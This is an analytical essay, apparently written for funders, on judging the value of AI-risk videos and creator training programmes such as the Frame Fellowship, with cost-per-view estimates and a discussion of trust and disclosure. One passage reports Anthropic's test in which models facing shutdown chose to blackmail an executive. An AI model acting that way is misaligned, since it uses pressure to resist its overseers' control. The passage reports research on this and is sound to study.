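| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models (first two experiments) | 13.9 points |

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more.

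AI seems to have won largely by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, which is a reason to worry about automating outreach.

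A funder can't infer from this that AI-written videos would persuade better than human-made ones. A video has a fixed length and can't answer the viewer, so it lacks the advantage that mattered in the experiments. The proposals concerned ordinary British policies, not AI risk. The participants were paid volunteers, and Hackenburg and colleagues say such long conversations are hard to reproduce elsewhere. They also point out that for mass persuasion, the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

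Suppose the funder adds a link to a chatbot at the end of her video, and 0.5% of her 400,000 viewers use it, producing 2,000 conversations. Even if a conversation changes beliefs ten times as much as the video does, the chatbot adds only 5% to the total effect. It might still be worth including, since it would cost very little.

The researchers also ran a long follow-up, which the experiments on AI risk messages lack. After a median of ten months, the effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If it shrank at a steady rate, it halved about every 16 weeks. The effect of talking to a person fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the true effect could be zero by then. Halving every 12 weeks therefore looks more realistic for the funder's video than halving every two weeks, the other rate she considered. However, the effect of a 20-minute video may fade faster than that of a conversation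 in which people had to defend their views.

### Labels and trust

Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether they were talking to AI, but they cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. That finding applies to people who read the message, and a label could still put people off clicking on it.

Surveys suggest that many people care whether music is AI-made even when they can't hear the difference. In an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, commissioned by Deezer, 97% failed to tell fully AI-generated songs from a human-made one, yet 80% wanted clear labels on AI music. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a survey by the data company Luminate in which interest in AI music fell between May and November. People may want different things from a song and an explanation, so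 the funder should test how they respond to her own video. She can offer people a choice of videos, show a random half of the people an AI label on hers, and compare how often each half picks it. Some viewers might find it hypocritical to use AI in a video that warns about AI, while others might not care.

### What stays scarce

If anyone can make a video cheaply, a grant adds most when it pays for something other producers can't easily get. New findings are the clearest example. Other creators will soon retell them, but a funder who cares about what the public learns, rather than which channel gets the views, can count those retellings among the grant's benefits.

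Credible speakers are also hard to copy. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's advantage over strangers may not hold against people the audience already knows and trusts. An AI tool that can write a competent script for nurses still can't supply a nurse whom thousands of other nurses have followed for years.

Reaching existing audiences may become more expensive as producers compete for them. Suppose creators with large audiences in the invented market raise their sponsorship prices until distribution costs $14,600 per video instead of $2,000. Each video then costs $20,000 again, and the creators receive all the savings from cheap production. A funder who expects this has reason to sign longer agreements with creators now.

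Good scripts may not stay scarce for long. AI in Context took three or four weeks to script each of its first two videos. Good writing still takes time, but AI models are getting better at it. A funder has more reason to pay for what the writer knows or has found out than for the script itself.

The budget should reflect these differences. If production used to take $70,000 of a $100,000 grant and now takes $7,000, the applicant can ask for less money or put the $63,000 saved into research and distribution. An applicant who still asks for $70,000 for production should be able to explain what viewers get for it.

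### Small audiences and other languages

Cheap tools can also raise the value of the next grant by making it worthwhile to reach audiences nobody serves yet. If a view is worth 20 cents, a $20,000 video needs 100,000 views to justify its cost. Adapting a finished script for another language or profession avoids most of the research. An adaptation that costs $4,000 ($600 for a fluent specialist to check it, $1,400 for production and $2,000 for distribution) needs only 20,000 views.

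The views are also more likely to be new. If 90% of those 20,000 views go to people who would otherwise have watched nothing on the subject, each new view costs 22 cents, compared with $2 in the crowded market. The 90% is an assumption, and chatbots also answer questions in many languages, but new views would still cost less than in the crowded market even if the estimate were off by a fair amount.

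So far, AI-generated text has spread much faster in English than in other languages. Visokay and colleagues found it on 17.0% of pages with no English, about half the share for pages solely in English. Since January 2025, the share has grown by 4.8 percentage points a year on pages with no English and by 10.8 on English ones. Competition from AI-generated text may therefore be weaker outside English, but the figures also suggest that cheap tools aren't automatically used most where there is the least content.

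A neglected audience may still be a poor choice for a particular funder. A video in Swahili may be one of the first on its subject but do little for a funder who wants a law passed in Washington. She might do better to adapt the script for Spanish-speaking voters in the United States, or for American pastors. Ten adaptations at $4,000 each would cost $40,000 of her $100,000, and she could drop the least promising after seeing how each audience responds to the first few. The $600 translation check is worth paying for, because she may have no other way of knowing whether a cautious estimate has become a prediction in translation.

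## Valuing a training programme for content creators

Credible speakers remain scarce even when content is cheap to produce, and training is one way to get more of them. The funder with $100,000 can pay for places in a residential programme where creators spend several weeks making content about AI, with mentors and help with living costs. Most of the value comes from the videos they make over the following years, so she can't judge the programme by what they publish during it.

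### What training adds

The extra audience from one cohort is:

extra views = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) + *F* × (*s*₁ × *v*₁ − *s*₀ × *v*₀) × *T*

*P*₁ is the number of views that the fellows' AI content gets during the programme. *F* is the number of fellows, *s*₁ is the share of them still making such content a year later, and *v*₁ is the number of views each of those fellows gets per year. *P*₀, *s*₀ and *v*₀ are what these quantities would have been if the same people had never joined. *T* is the number of years the difference between the two cases lasts. The funder can use viewer-minutes or QAVM in place of views.

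The table gives invented figures for ten fellows at $25,000 each, counting only the first year after the programme.

| | With training | Without training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views during the eight weeks | 5 million | 2 million | 3 million |
| Fellows still producing a year later | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Yearly views for each of them | 3 million | 2 million | 1 million |
| Yearly views for the whole cohort | 18 million | 8 million | 10 million |

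The programme adds 13 million views for $250,000, or 1.9 cents each, while YouTube advertising costs about 3 cents a view. A funder who counted only the 5 million views during the programme would get 5 cents a view and reject the programme. But if six of the ten fellows would have kept going without training, with 2.5 million views a year each, the programme adds only 6 million views, at 4.2 cents each, and advertising is cheaper. The funding decision can therefore depend on her estimate of what the fellows would have done without the programme, which is the number she knows least about.

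Views during the programme are a poor guide to later ones. They may be too low, because fellows spend part of the eight weeks learning and trying formats that may take months to attract viewers. But fellows also work full-time during the programme, among people who help with their videos, so their output may drop once they are back in a job with nobody to film them.

The number of applicants matters because it affects who gets in. A programme that admits the most accomplished tenth of its applicants will have impressive alumni even if it teaches them nothing, since strong applicants raise *v*₀ as well as *v*₁. A programme adds the most value by admitting the people it will change most. These could include a nurse with 3,000 followers and a gift for explaining things, or a YouTuber with a million subscribers who has never mentioned AI, because without the programme she would reach nobody with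 content about it.

Grants that fellows later receive because of the training are part of its cost, since the funders could have given that money to creators outside the programme. Suppose five of the ten fellows later get $40,000 each from other funders, and only two would have done so without the training. The extra $120,000 raises the total cost to $370,000 and the cost per added view from 1.9 to 2.8 cents, which removes nearly all of the advantage over advertising.

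### The Frame Fellowship

The best-documented programme of this kind, the Frame Fellowship in San Francisco, grew out of the QAVM study. Austin Chen, who wrote the study with Abramovitch, co-founded Frame with Akshyae Singh. In Manifund's *Find funding, fast*, he recalls marvelling at how cheaply AI safety videos reached people and wanting a programme for TikTok creators like MATS, which mentors AI safety researchers.

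The original pitch from Mox proposed three months of full-time work for twenty fellows. It opened with the claim that each dollar spent on AI safety video yields about 120 viewer-minutes. But that figure is an average for spending on videos, mostly by channels that already had an audience. A programme for emerging creators also has to pay for training and for fellows who never find an audience.

The first cohort was smaller and shorter than Mox had planned. *The Quest to Find the Next Big Communicators in AI Safety* (Singh, 2026) reports that Frame admitted 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants, and that between January and March they made over 260 pieces of content, which drew an estimated 7 million views in eight weeks. Each fellow made about three pieces a week, and the pieces averaged roughly 27,000 views each, though the median was probably far lower.

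Frame doesn't appear to have published its budget, but one fellow's appeal for money gives a rough idea of part of it. In *AI Safety Communication FRAME Fellowship*, Sixsmith asked donors for $12,500 to cover flights from the Netherlands, accommodation, food and other living expenses for the eight weeks. Yet Frame had advertised the places as fully funded, with flights, housing, meals and a stipend, in Effective Altruism's *The Frame Fellowship*. Perhaps the funding wasn't certain when Sixsmith wrote, or didn't cover every fellow.

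Frame's 11 fellows cost $137,500 at $12,500 each, not counting staff, studios or mentors. At that cost, the average view would have had to last 2 minutes and 21 seconds for the programme to reach 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. If the average view lasted 30 seconds, which seems more likely if most of the pieces were short clips, the programme produced about 25 viewer-minutes per dollar.

Another way to judge the 7 million views is by what they would have cost elsewhere. Singh himself proposed an alternative in *The first AI Safety Creator Affiliate Program* (2025), which would pay creators with 10,000 to 100,000 followers between $100 and $400 for each short video, depending on its views after a week. He estimated that this would cost $3.90 to $5 per thousand views, compared with $10 to $30 for traditional advertising.

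| Way of buying 7 million views | Price per 1,000 views | Total | Per Frame fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying small creators, on Singh's projection | $3.90–5 | $27,000–35,000 | $2,500–3,200 |
| Advertising, on Singh's range | $10–30 | $70,000–210,000 | $6,400–19,100 |
| YouTube advertising, at 3 cents a view | $30 | $210,000 | $19,100 |

Frame's views were cheaper than advertising even at Singh's lowest price if the programme cost less than $70,000, and more expensive even at his highest if it cost more than $210,000. Living expenses alone probably put the cost between those figures. The commissioning scheme would have been much cheaper if it had worked as planned. Singh based that projection on about 15 videos and a million views, and his lowest tier would have paid $100 for a video with only 5,000 views, which is $20 per thousand.

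This comparison favours Frame in two ways. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that only 60% of the fellows' content had to concern AI's effects on society. If that content drew the same share of views, it received 4.2 million, which would have cost $42,000 to $126,000 to buy through advertising. The fellows were also already creators, so some of those views would have come without Frame. In Frame's favour, most of its viewers had chosen to watch. More importantly, the comparison omits everything the fellows made after March, and a full year's results won't exist until the spring of 2027.

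Singh drew five lessons from the first cohort:

- The programme should concentrate on inputs, such as more videos, faster feedback and calls to action that fit a theory of change, and let the outcomes follow.
- Fellows need a clearer schedule with weekly deliverables. Reimbursements and visa paperwork also took much longer than he had planned.
- Eight weeks was too short.
- Frame needs more staff.
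- Mentors and partner organisations, who mostly gave single sessions, should work with particular creators.

His emphasis on inputs is sensible for a programme whose benefits come later, since a fellow chasing views in week three will copy whatever already gets them. But it doesn't help a funder decide whether to pay for the next cohort, because more videos and faster feedback are worth funding only if they lead to a larger or better-informed audience. The mentors can't help much with measuring that. In the discussion under *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context*, the channel's team, which mentored Frame fellows, said it had no final metric yet and didn't know how much impact it was having.

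In August 2026 Singh announced a second cohort of 14 fellows, which was due to run for ten weeks from 7 September to 15 November. Frame changed the kind of fellow it recruited as well as the programme's length. The new fellows include a former CNBC correspondent, an advertising director who has won two Cannes Lions, and the founder of EO, an interview channel with over a million subscribers. Several were to work inside organisations such as the Center for AI Safety and the Midas Project. People like these need less help with filming, so Frame contributes mostly by getting them to cover AI and introducing them to researchers. EO was already a partner of the first cohort, so its founder might have covered AI anyway.

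A few fellows may account for most of what Frame achieves. Mox advertised the programme as a search for "America's Next Top AI Safety Communicator", and Singh writes of finding the next Rob Miles. If each fellow has a 2% chance of becoming that influential, a cohort of 11 has a 20% chance of producing at least one, so a funder who supports the programme for this reason should expect most cohorts to look disappointing. Singh wants to have trained more than 120 creators within a year. That would raise the chance to 91% if the odds for each fellow stayed the same, but they would probably be lower for later fellows if the programme admits the strongest applicants first.

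### Warning signs in the results

Most of what the public knows about Frame's results comes from Singh, who was raising money for the second cohort in the same article. The numbers may be right, but creators and platforms count views in different ways, and growth figures are easy to misread. Singh says many fellows multiplied their audience by 2 to 12. One of them, Mateus De Sousa, went from 1,500 followers to more than 5,000, and his average views per video rose from 20,000 to 200,000. A single hit can raise an average that much. If nine videos get 20,000 views each and a tenth gets 1.82 million, the average is 200,000 but the median is still 20,000. The funder should ask for the views of every video in the six months before and after the programme, taken from each channel's own statistics.

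Some of the successes Singh describes also began before the programme. He mentions that a UC Berkeley course now requires students to watch Michael Trazzi's video on SB-1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Trazzi released it in May 2025, eight months before he became a fellow, and Singh had already named him as a leading creator in the field. Sixsmith had already built several social media pages with over 50,000 followers each and won the grand prize in an FLI contest for a video about AI risk. Both might have kept working on AI without Frame. Another fellow, Veronica Hylak, says that without it she would have made perhaps 5% of the progress she made in two months. This is the relevant comparison, but she made it from memory, in a testimonial that the organiser chose.

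Comparing Frame's fellows with the applicants it turned away could give a better answer. At least 139 applicants didn't get a place, and some of them presumably kept making videos, whose view counts are public. Using all of them would make the programme look more effective than it is, because Frame picked the candidates it thought best. It would be fairer to use only the applicants who narrowly missed out. Better still, Frame could choose the obvious candidates as usual and draw lots for the last few places.

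One cohort would be too small to show whether a programme makes its fellows more likely to keep producing content. If 60% of fellows and 40% of similar applicants are still producing a year later, a researcher needs about 95 people in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. That is roughly seven cohorts of 14, so several programmes would have to pool their records. Starting to keep those records now takes little effort, and without a plan to follow rejected applicants, running more cohorts will not improve a programme's estimate of its effect.

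Singh's most impressive figure is that 60% of the fellows (six or seven people) later received funding, contracts or partnerships, from sources including FLI, ControlAI, BlueDot Impact and the Seismic Foundation. This is evidence that people who know the field thought the fellows were worth paying. But ControlAI and Seismic, which hired De Sousa, are partners of Frame, and FLI had given Sixsmith his prize before the programme began. Sixsmith's appeal also lists three other applications for support, to Coefficient Giving, the Long-Term Future Fund and FLI. If the same few organisations help to run a programme, fund its graduates and then cite that funding as a sign of success, they have mostly confirmed their own judgement. Income from viewers or advertisers, or a job at a media company with no stake in AI safety, would be more independent evidence.

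### Plz Don't Kill Us

In July 2026, nearly 60 creators moved into Lighthaven, an event venue in Berkeley, for a month-long bootcamp called Plz Don't Kill Us. They lived there rent-free, and each had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day. Anyone who missed the daily deadline, set just before midnight, had to leave. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* reports that MIRI paid part of the cost. Aella, a writer and sex worker popular among rationalists, and Ronny Fernandez, who works at Lighthaven, came up with the idea.

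Frame required most of its fellows' work to be about AI, but Aella and Fernandez tried hard to persuade their fellows that they didn't have to mention it. The videos could be about anything, as long as they weren't carelessly misinformed or needlessly cruel. Aella and Fernandez hoped that creators who kept their own style would earn their audiences' trust, and that some would become famous enough to be useful allies later. The organiser keltan, a MIRI employee, hoped the programme would get more views per dollar than advertising.

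Most of the programme's cost is unknown. Fellows received a $2,000 stipend, according to Gazetteer SF's *Aella wants to know how you’d defile a cow*. Stipends for 60 people come to $120,000, which would have bought 4 million advertising views at 3 cents each. Lodging, food and staff were additional costs. CJ the X, a video essayist who mentored the fellows, called the programme a "multi-million-dollar thing", though only in passing. If the total was $2 million, the fellows needed 67 million views to match advertising, or about 37,000 for each of the roughly 1,800 videos they would have made if nobody had dropped out.

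The bigger problem is deciding which views to count. The most watched video on the programme's feed was a sketch about a woman running to hug her best friend. Avisha NessAiver, an experienced science communicator, got more than 6 million views for a video that corrected exaggerated claims about how much water data centres use. At 3 cents a view, the video was worth $180,000 in advertising, enough to cover all the stipends. But it defended AI against a common criticism, so none of those views count as AI risk communication. By keltan's measure, the programme could succeed even if no viewer heard that AI might be dangerous.

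Views of unrelated videos could still have value if they build an audience that later hears about AI. Suppose five of the 60 fellows gain a large following because of the programme, and each then makes four videos a year on AI risk that get 200,000 views apiece. That is 4 million views a year, so one year would repay the stipends if the views are valued at advertising prices. Nobody will know for some time whether even five will do this. During the programme, Avalon Warren, a fellow with 1.3 million followers who had mostly posted about hair, make-up and fashion, made a video about the break-in at Hugging Face. A specialist channel can't reach people like her followers. But she already had them when she joined, so the programme can take credit only for her choice of subject, and it matters a good deal whether she makes more videos about AI.

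Transformer's journalist visited Lighthaven twice and found a mixed group that included an opera singer, a Chilean law student who makes science videos in Spanish, and some committed rationalists who dislike short videos. Over a dozen fellows said they were having an unusually good time. Most of them had no viral hit. When the programme ended, keltan thought its main contribution had been finding overlooked, valuable people and getting them to work on AI. That is a reasonable aim, but he had proposed to measure a different one. The organisers were already inviting people to apply for the next round, though they hadn't yet reviewed the results.

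The fellows' message about AI barely varied, despite the freedom they had. Fernandez said he would encourage anyone who wanted to argue against taking extinction seriously, but the journalist watched hundreds of videos and found none with that argument. At a protest in San Francisco that month, the journalist saw many posters made at the bootcamp, including one that read "EVEN THE CEOs WILL DIE".

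This doesn't prove that anyone felt pressure to agree. Sceptics may not have applied, or they may have taken the organisers at their word and posted about something else. But Fernandez worried that fellows who thought he and Aella were cool would have a reason to agree with them. They made nearly all the admissions decisions, and almost every fellow the journalist asked had applied because of Aella. The cow question narrowed the pool of applicants further, since the organisers meant it to put off people who wouldn't fit in. A programme that wants to reach churchgoers or parents' groups would lose some of its best candidates by asking such a question.

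Each extra creator adds less value when creators converge on the same message. Sixty people with different audiences are worth more than one person with the same total following partly because each can find an argument that suits the people who already trust them. If they all warn of extinction, they spread the concern that the public ranks lowest. The opera singer told the journalist that her friends react to AI with disgust, and that the protest had given her the same feeling. CJ suspects that without a moral argument, such as the power of billionaires for the left or the weakening of families for the right, the programme can only reach people who already agree with its founders. CJ may be too pessimistic about reach, given followers like Warren's, but the programme could reach people without persuading them.

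### Paying creators who already have an audience

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) Digital Media Accelerator skips most of the training and funds people who can already make videos. FLI especially wants applicants who will make AI safety a regular part of their output, which should be cheaper in the long run than paying for every episode. It also requires creators to disclose its support. In September 2026, it prioritised three subjects: the race to replace human workers, harmful incidents involving advanced AI, and how people could lose control of it.

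If the accelerator had spent its planned $100,000 a month for a full year, the 30 projects it had funded by April 2026 would have received an average of $40,000 each. Individual grants may be far from that average, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also makes larger ones outside the accelerator. Its *AI Narrative Project* (2026) records $250,000 to encourage storytellers to cover AI safety in the mass media. A funder who wants to add to this funding should ask FLI which good applications it turned down for lack of money. If there were none, her $100,000 would probably pay for projects that FLI would have funded anyway or had judged too weak.

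The Center for AI Safety works with much better-known creators. In October, it supported Team Human, a campaign for an international slowdown of AI development. More than 60 creators lead the campaign, including Mark Rober and the animation channel Kurzgesagt, according to the Center's *AISN #83*. The Center says they have more than 300 million subscribers between them. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) points out that this figure counts subscriptions rather than different people, and that subscribers haven't endorsed anything. Team Human says it didn't pay creators to join, but the Center separately sponsors some videos on AI safety.

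The Center's payments for sponsored videos aren't public, so outsiders can't calculate a price per view. Its role in Team Human suggests that some creators with huge audiences will speak about AI for free if someone organises them. If so, funding the organising could be worth far more than funding videos. The funder would still need to know how many of these creators were already planning to cover AI, particularly after the summer's incidents.

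Advising established creators is another cheap option. The French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) helped YouTubers with their videos on AI risk, one of which got over 4 million views. *Scaling AI safety awareness via content creators*, CeSIA's proposal on Manifund, sought $18,000 to $36,000 for one person to do this for three to six months, but didn't get it. If six months of advice led to one more video of that size, each view would cost 0.9 cents. However, CeSIA cites its best result, and the YouTuber might have made the video without help. In that case the advice only improved the video's accuracy, which still has some value with an audience of 4 million.

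### When training beats commissioning

To compare training with commissioning, the funder can calculate how many extra views each fellow has to bring in:

extra views needed = cost of a place ÷ price of a view bought another way

If a place costs $25,000, the answers differ widely. The table's figure of $5 per thousand views is the top of Singh's projected range for small creators, and its $30 figure is based on YouTube advertising, which costs 3 cents a view. For a more expensive commission, the table uses $5,000 per TikTok video and assumes that each video gets 100,000 views, which comes to $50 per thousand. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* reports that agencies offered influencers $5,000 per video in Build American AI's campaign about China.

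| Alternative to training | Price per 1,000 views | Extra views each fellow must add |
|---|---|---|
| Short videos by small creators | $5 | 5 million |
| YouTube advertising | $30 | 830,000 |
| A $5,000 TikTok video | $50 | 500,000 |

An extra 500,000 views over a few years seems achievable for a decent creator, while an extra 5 million would take a very successful one. So if the funder can buy good videos at $5 per thousand views, she should buy them, and training only makes sense if she can't. She would quickly find out whether she can by commissioning ten videos.

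Training has the advantage over sponsorship when the right creator doesn't exist yet. For example, a funder can't sponsor a trusted nurse to explain AI to other nurses if no such nurse is making videos. Training also has the advantage when fellows can later support themselves, because creators who earn a living from covering AI keep going after the funding ends, whereas commissioned creators stop. De Sousa was able to continue with a year of funding from FLI, but that doesn't yet show he can continue without grants.

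Trained communicators can be useful even if they never build a channel. The magazine Asterisk runs a blogging fellowship that received $60,000 through the Manifund site in June 2025, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. One funder who gave it $10,000 on Manifund argued that producing writers matters at least as much as producing writing, because Manifund and many similar organisations struggle to hire good writers. View counts don't measure this benefit, but a funder can do so by asking how many graduates took jobs that employers had been trying to fill.

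Training people where they already live may cost less than bringing them to San Francisco. Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026) describes a ten-month fellowship that gives nine journalists up to $25,000 each, or $2,500 a month. Sixsmith's eight weeks came to more than $6,000 a month. The Pulitzer fellowship isn't AI risk communication, because the journalists investigate AI's present effects and the Center is critical of extinction narratives. But the same format could be used for AI risk, and most of the journalists report for an outlet that already has readers. Fellows who trained at home would miss the chance meetings that Frame's fellows valued, including time with researchers they had followed for years.

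Commissioning is better when the message has a deadline. A bill may come to a vote in six weeks, while someone who starts training today might need a year to find an audience. Commissioning also suits funders who think advanced AI will arrive soon. The AI in Context team takes that possibility seriously enough to dislike spending more than about three months on a video, and a programme whose benefits arrive in 2028 should look worse still to someone who shares that view. In the invented cohort, a funder who counts post-training views only for the first six months would credit the programme with 5 million of them instead of 10 million, and each added view would cost 3.1 cents instead of 1.9.

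She also doesn't have to pay for everything in advance. With $100,000, she could pay for two places now and hold back the other $50,000 until the programme's earlier graduates have been working for a year. If most of them are still covering AI, and doing clearly better than applicants who just missed a place, she buys two more places. Otherwise, she can spend the rest on commissions.

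## Counting the costs to trust and accuracy

Whether the funder pays for training or for a finished video, her estimates so far have treated a video that nobody watches as the worst outcome. A popular video can be worse than that if it misleads people or gives them a reason to distrust later warnings. She can allow for this by subtracting two losses:

net gain = *G* − *M* − *p* × *L*

*G* is the number of people the video leaves concerned after 12 weeks. *M* is the number of those people who later stop being concerned because they learn that the video misled them. *p* is the probability that the video causes a public controversy, and *L* is the number of concerned people the whole field would lose if it did. *G* already accounts for viewers whom the video puts off immediately, but it doesn't account for *M* or *L*, because participants in a survey experiment don't see a later exposé and most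 of the people in *L* may never have watched the video.

Under the more hopeful of the funder's earlier assumptions, her $100,000 video leaves 8,000 more people concerned after 12 weeks. Suppose that all outreach so far has left a million people concerned and that a controversy would lose 2% of them, or 20,000. A 10% chance of controversy then means an expected loss of 2,000 people, a quarter of the gain, and a 40% chance cancels the gain. The figures are invented, but even a small risk matters when the field has much more to lose than one video can add.

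### Sponsorship and disclosure

On 5 September 2026, the German physicist Sabine Hossenfelder released a video called "I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us". A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026) ("Who is making us anxious about AI?"), says she refused a high fee from a lobbying group that wouldn't name its client. It adds that the group had already written the script, including the papers she should cite and the fear she should show. These details come only from Huxiu and need more support. Huxiu found no evidence of who the client was, so no organisation has given its side.

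The unknown client didn't get a video, but the attempt may have harmed other organisations. The next day, Worrall (2026) passed the story on to readers of Watts Up With That, a website about global warming, in *I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us*, with a summary that mentions "murky motives" and "underhand tactics". Someone who first hears about AI risk communication this way may distrust even a creator who discloses every payment.

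Creators turn down money for different reasons and from different sides. In *Sophie & Jess from Artificial Insanity*, two laid-off Hollywood producers who host a podcast about AI talk to Shapira about turning down AI sponsors, which may well have been AI companies. Hank Green accepted ControlAI's money for SciShow and told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he wants to show viewers a variety of views. He leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". His answer is some evidence that a presenter can take a sponsor's money without adopting its opinion.

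Joe Hanson, who hosts the PBS series Be Smart, told Scientific American that all creators depend on a trusted relationship with their audience. He was talking about using AI tools, but the same applies to sponsors. Disclosing a payment may make viewers more sceptical of a video, but concealing it risks a much greater loss if somebody finds out. Suppose disclosure would cut the funder's gain by a tenth, from 8,000 people to 7,200. If she conceals the payment and someone reveals it, she loses all 8,000 and the field loses another 20,000. Concealment is then better only if the chance of discovery is below 800 ÷ 28,000, or about 3%. That would be optimistic, since one journalist linked more than 80 influencers to industry-funded posts by following shortened links. Even if nobody discovered the payment, viewers would be denied information they could reasonably want.

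The funder can replace the invented tenth with a measurement by showing a video to three groups. The first sees it without a sponsorship notice, the second sees it with one, and the third sees it without one and is then told about the payment. A week later, she asks all three groups how much they trust the creator, then shows them a warning from a different organisation and asks how much they trust that organisation. If the third group trusts it less than the others do, concealing the payment has reduced trust beyond the creator's channel.

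Disclosure doesn't end all suspicion. In *Guess Who Doesn't Think Human Extinction is Sci Fi?*, Woodhouse discloses at the start that the Midas Project employs him to make videos. One commenter still attributed warnings about AI risk to people with stock options who need hype before their companies go public. But nobody can later "expose" Woodhouse's employer, which matters because the Midas Project itself exposes undisclosed payments.

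### Accusations of manufactured support

The warning Jacob Coxon issued when he left Anthropic drew more than 170 million views, and viewers soon asked who had organised it. Elon Musk wrote that it "seems like a setup". Huxiu noted in mid-September that neither those who believed the warning nor those who called it a psychological operation had proved their case.

Later that month, Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics, reported that the communications firm DEY. had worked with Coxon while his post was spreading. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) describes the evidence as two unnamed sources and an email in which the firm tried to book him an interview on 9 September, the day after his post. That day, a Fox News presenter asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties, and he replied, "Not at all."

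If Pirate Wires is right, that answer was at best misleading. But the email doesn't show that the firm helped with the original post. Accounts also differ on how his friends helped. Huxiu, citing CNN, says they edited the text with him and that he arranged the first round of sharing in advance. RedState reports that he said he posted it and then asked about ten people to share it.

Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* points out that the investigation didn't challenge what Coxon said about AI. Hiring a firm to book interviews is normal, and admitting it would probably have done him little harm. His denial gave opponents something to use against the whole movement, because the same firm represents Eliezer Yudkowsky and works with MIRI.

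Paid campaigns that use ordinary people face a similar accusation. Huxiu reports that the firm recruiting creators for FLI's Protect What's Human campaign looks for builders, teachers, parents and veterans, doesn't require many followers, and pays within 10 to 15 working days. Huxiu calls the result bought public opinion, which is too strong, since a teacher can believe what she is paid to say and most Americans already wanted more regulation. But viewers who think she decided to speak up on her own are misled about how much spontaneous concern there is, so her post should disclose the payment as clearly as the recruitment page does.

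Huxiu also objects to a Center for AI Safety job advertisement that mentions building an "amplifier network" of creators and clip editors. Most of the listed duties are normal for a social media manager, but viewers who notice the same argument on many channels may assume that someone is directing those channels. The video *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI* groups SciShow, Kurzgesagt and Kyle Hill together and asks whether educational channels are doing public relations for the AI industry.

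This suspicion is common on the left as well. *Have we lost control over AI?* (Garzón, 2026) finds it odd that the people announcing the danger have the greatest financial interest in continuing. A post on fromjason.xyz accuses Green of repeating an argument AI companies use to get rules that would eliminate open-source competitors. Zvi replies in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that companies trying to spread the idea of extinction wouldn't discourage their own staff from discussing it, and that worried employees wouldn't have to resign to speak. This is a good argument about employees such as Coxon, who left before his Anthropic shares vested, but it is weaker for chief executives, who can issue the warnings that suit them while discouraging others. Funders can reduce the suspicion by supporting creators who are willing to criticise AI companies by name. Daniel Kokotajlo, a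 former OpenAI employee, told the Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy" with those companies.

### Titles and missing caveats

Drew Spartz changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title of his hit video. Both words come from Anthropic's research, but a title has no room for the conditions of that research. Huxiu describes the blackmail test, in which Anthropic gave models control of email at a fictional company. The models learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut them down at 5 p.m. Two of the 16 models chose blackmail in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately removed almost every legitimate alternative. Without a threat or a conflict over goals, the rate was zero, and Anthropic had never seen such behaviour in real use.

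A good video can explain all this to people who watch it, but many more people only see the title. If 5% of those who see a title click on it, 10 million views mean YouTube showed it about 200 million times. Some who scrolled past may now believe that a chatbot tried to kill someone. Nobody knows how many, but a funder can find out before release by showing people each candidate title and asking whether a real person was in danger.

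Suppose a more alarming title doubles the reach of the funder's video, raising *G* from 8,000 to 16,000. But suppose also that 30% of those people later learn that the title misled them and drop the view, and that the chance of a controversy rises from 10% to 30%.

| | Accurate title | Exaggerated title |
|---|---|---|
| People concerned after 12 weeks | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| People who later feel misled | 0 | 4,800 |
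| Expected loss to the whole field | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Net gain | 6,000 | 5,200 |

The exaggerated title is slightly worse overall, but only because it harms other people's work. A creator who ignores that harm will count a gain of 11,200 against 8,000 and choose the exaggeration.

Critics of 80,000 Hours' AI 2027 video object mainly to what it leaves out. One reader of the organisation's retrospective argued that viewers should have heard three things:

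- The scenario depends heavily on its authors' subjective guesses.
- Critics say the authors' modelling choices largely determine its timeline, whatever data they put in.
- The forecast extrapolates a graph from the research organisation METR of how long a task AI can complete, and several critics dispute what anyone can conclude from that graph.

The same reader thought the video implied more agreement among experts than there is. In a 2025 survey, 76% of AI experts said scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce human-level general intelligence. Expert opinion may have changed, because AI progressed quickly in 2026. But even if the scenario turns out roughly right, viewers in 2025 needed to know how much of it was guesswork to judge it properly. Some YouTube commenters also called the video speculative or alarmist, although 97.3% of its ratings were likes.

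Checking each sentence wouldn't catch this kind of problem. Another reader went through the transcript of a different AI risk video and found only one plainly false statement, about a supposed promise by OpenAI not to work with militaries. He still wouldn't recommend the video, because he thought its makers had designed it to lead viewers to one conclusion. A fact-checker should therefore also ask what an informed critic would say is missing. Spartz has recently turned to stories about how AI might take over, which he says evoke "the most primal caveman emotion", and stories leave less room for critics' objections.

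Some people in the field think caution does more damage. One forum commenter counted nine emails about AI safety in a week, averaging 2,699 words, and said most people will never read anything like that. He believes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* could have started a mass debate if other safety advocates hadn't kept qualifying its message. He thinks advocates should alarm the public first and explain the complications once people are paying attention.

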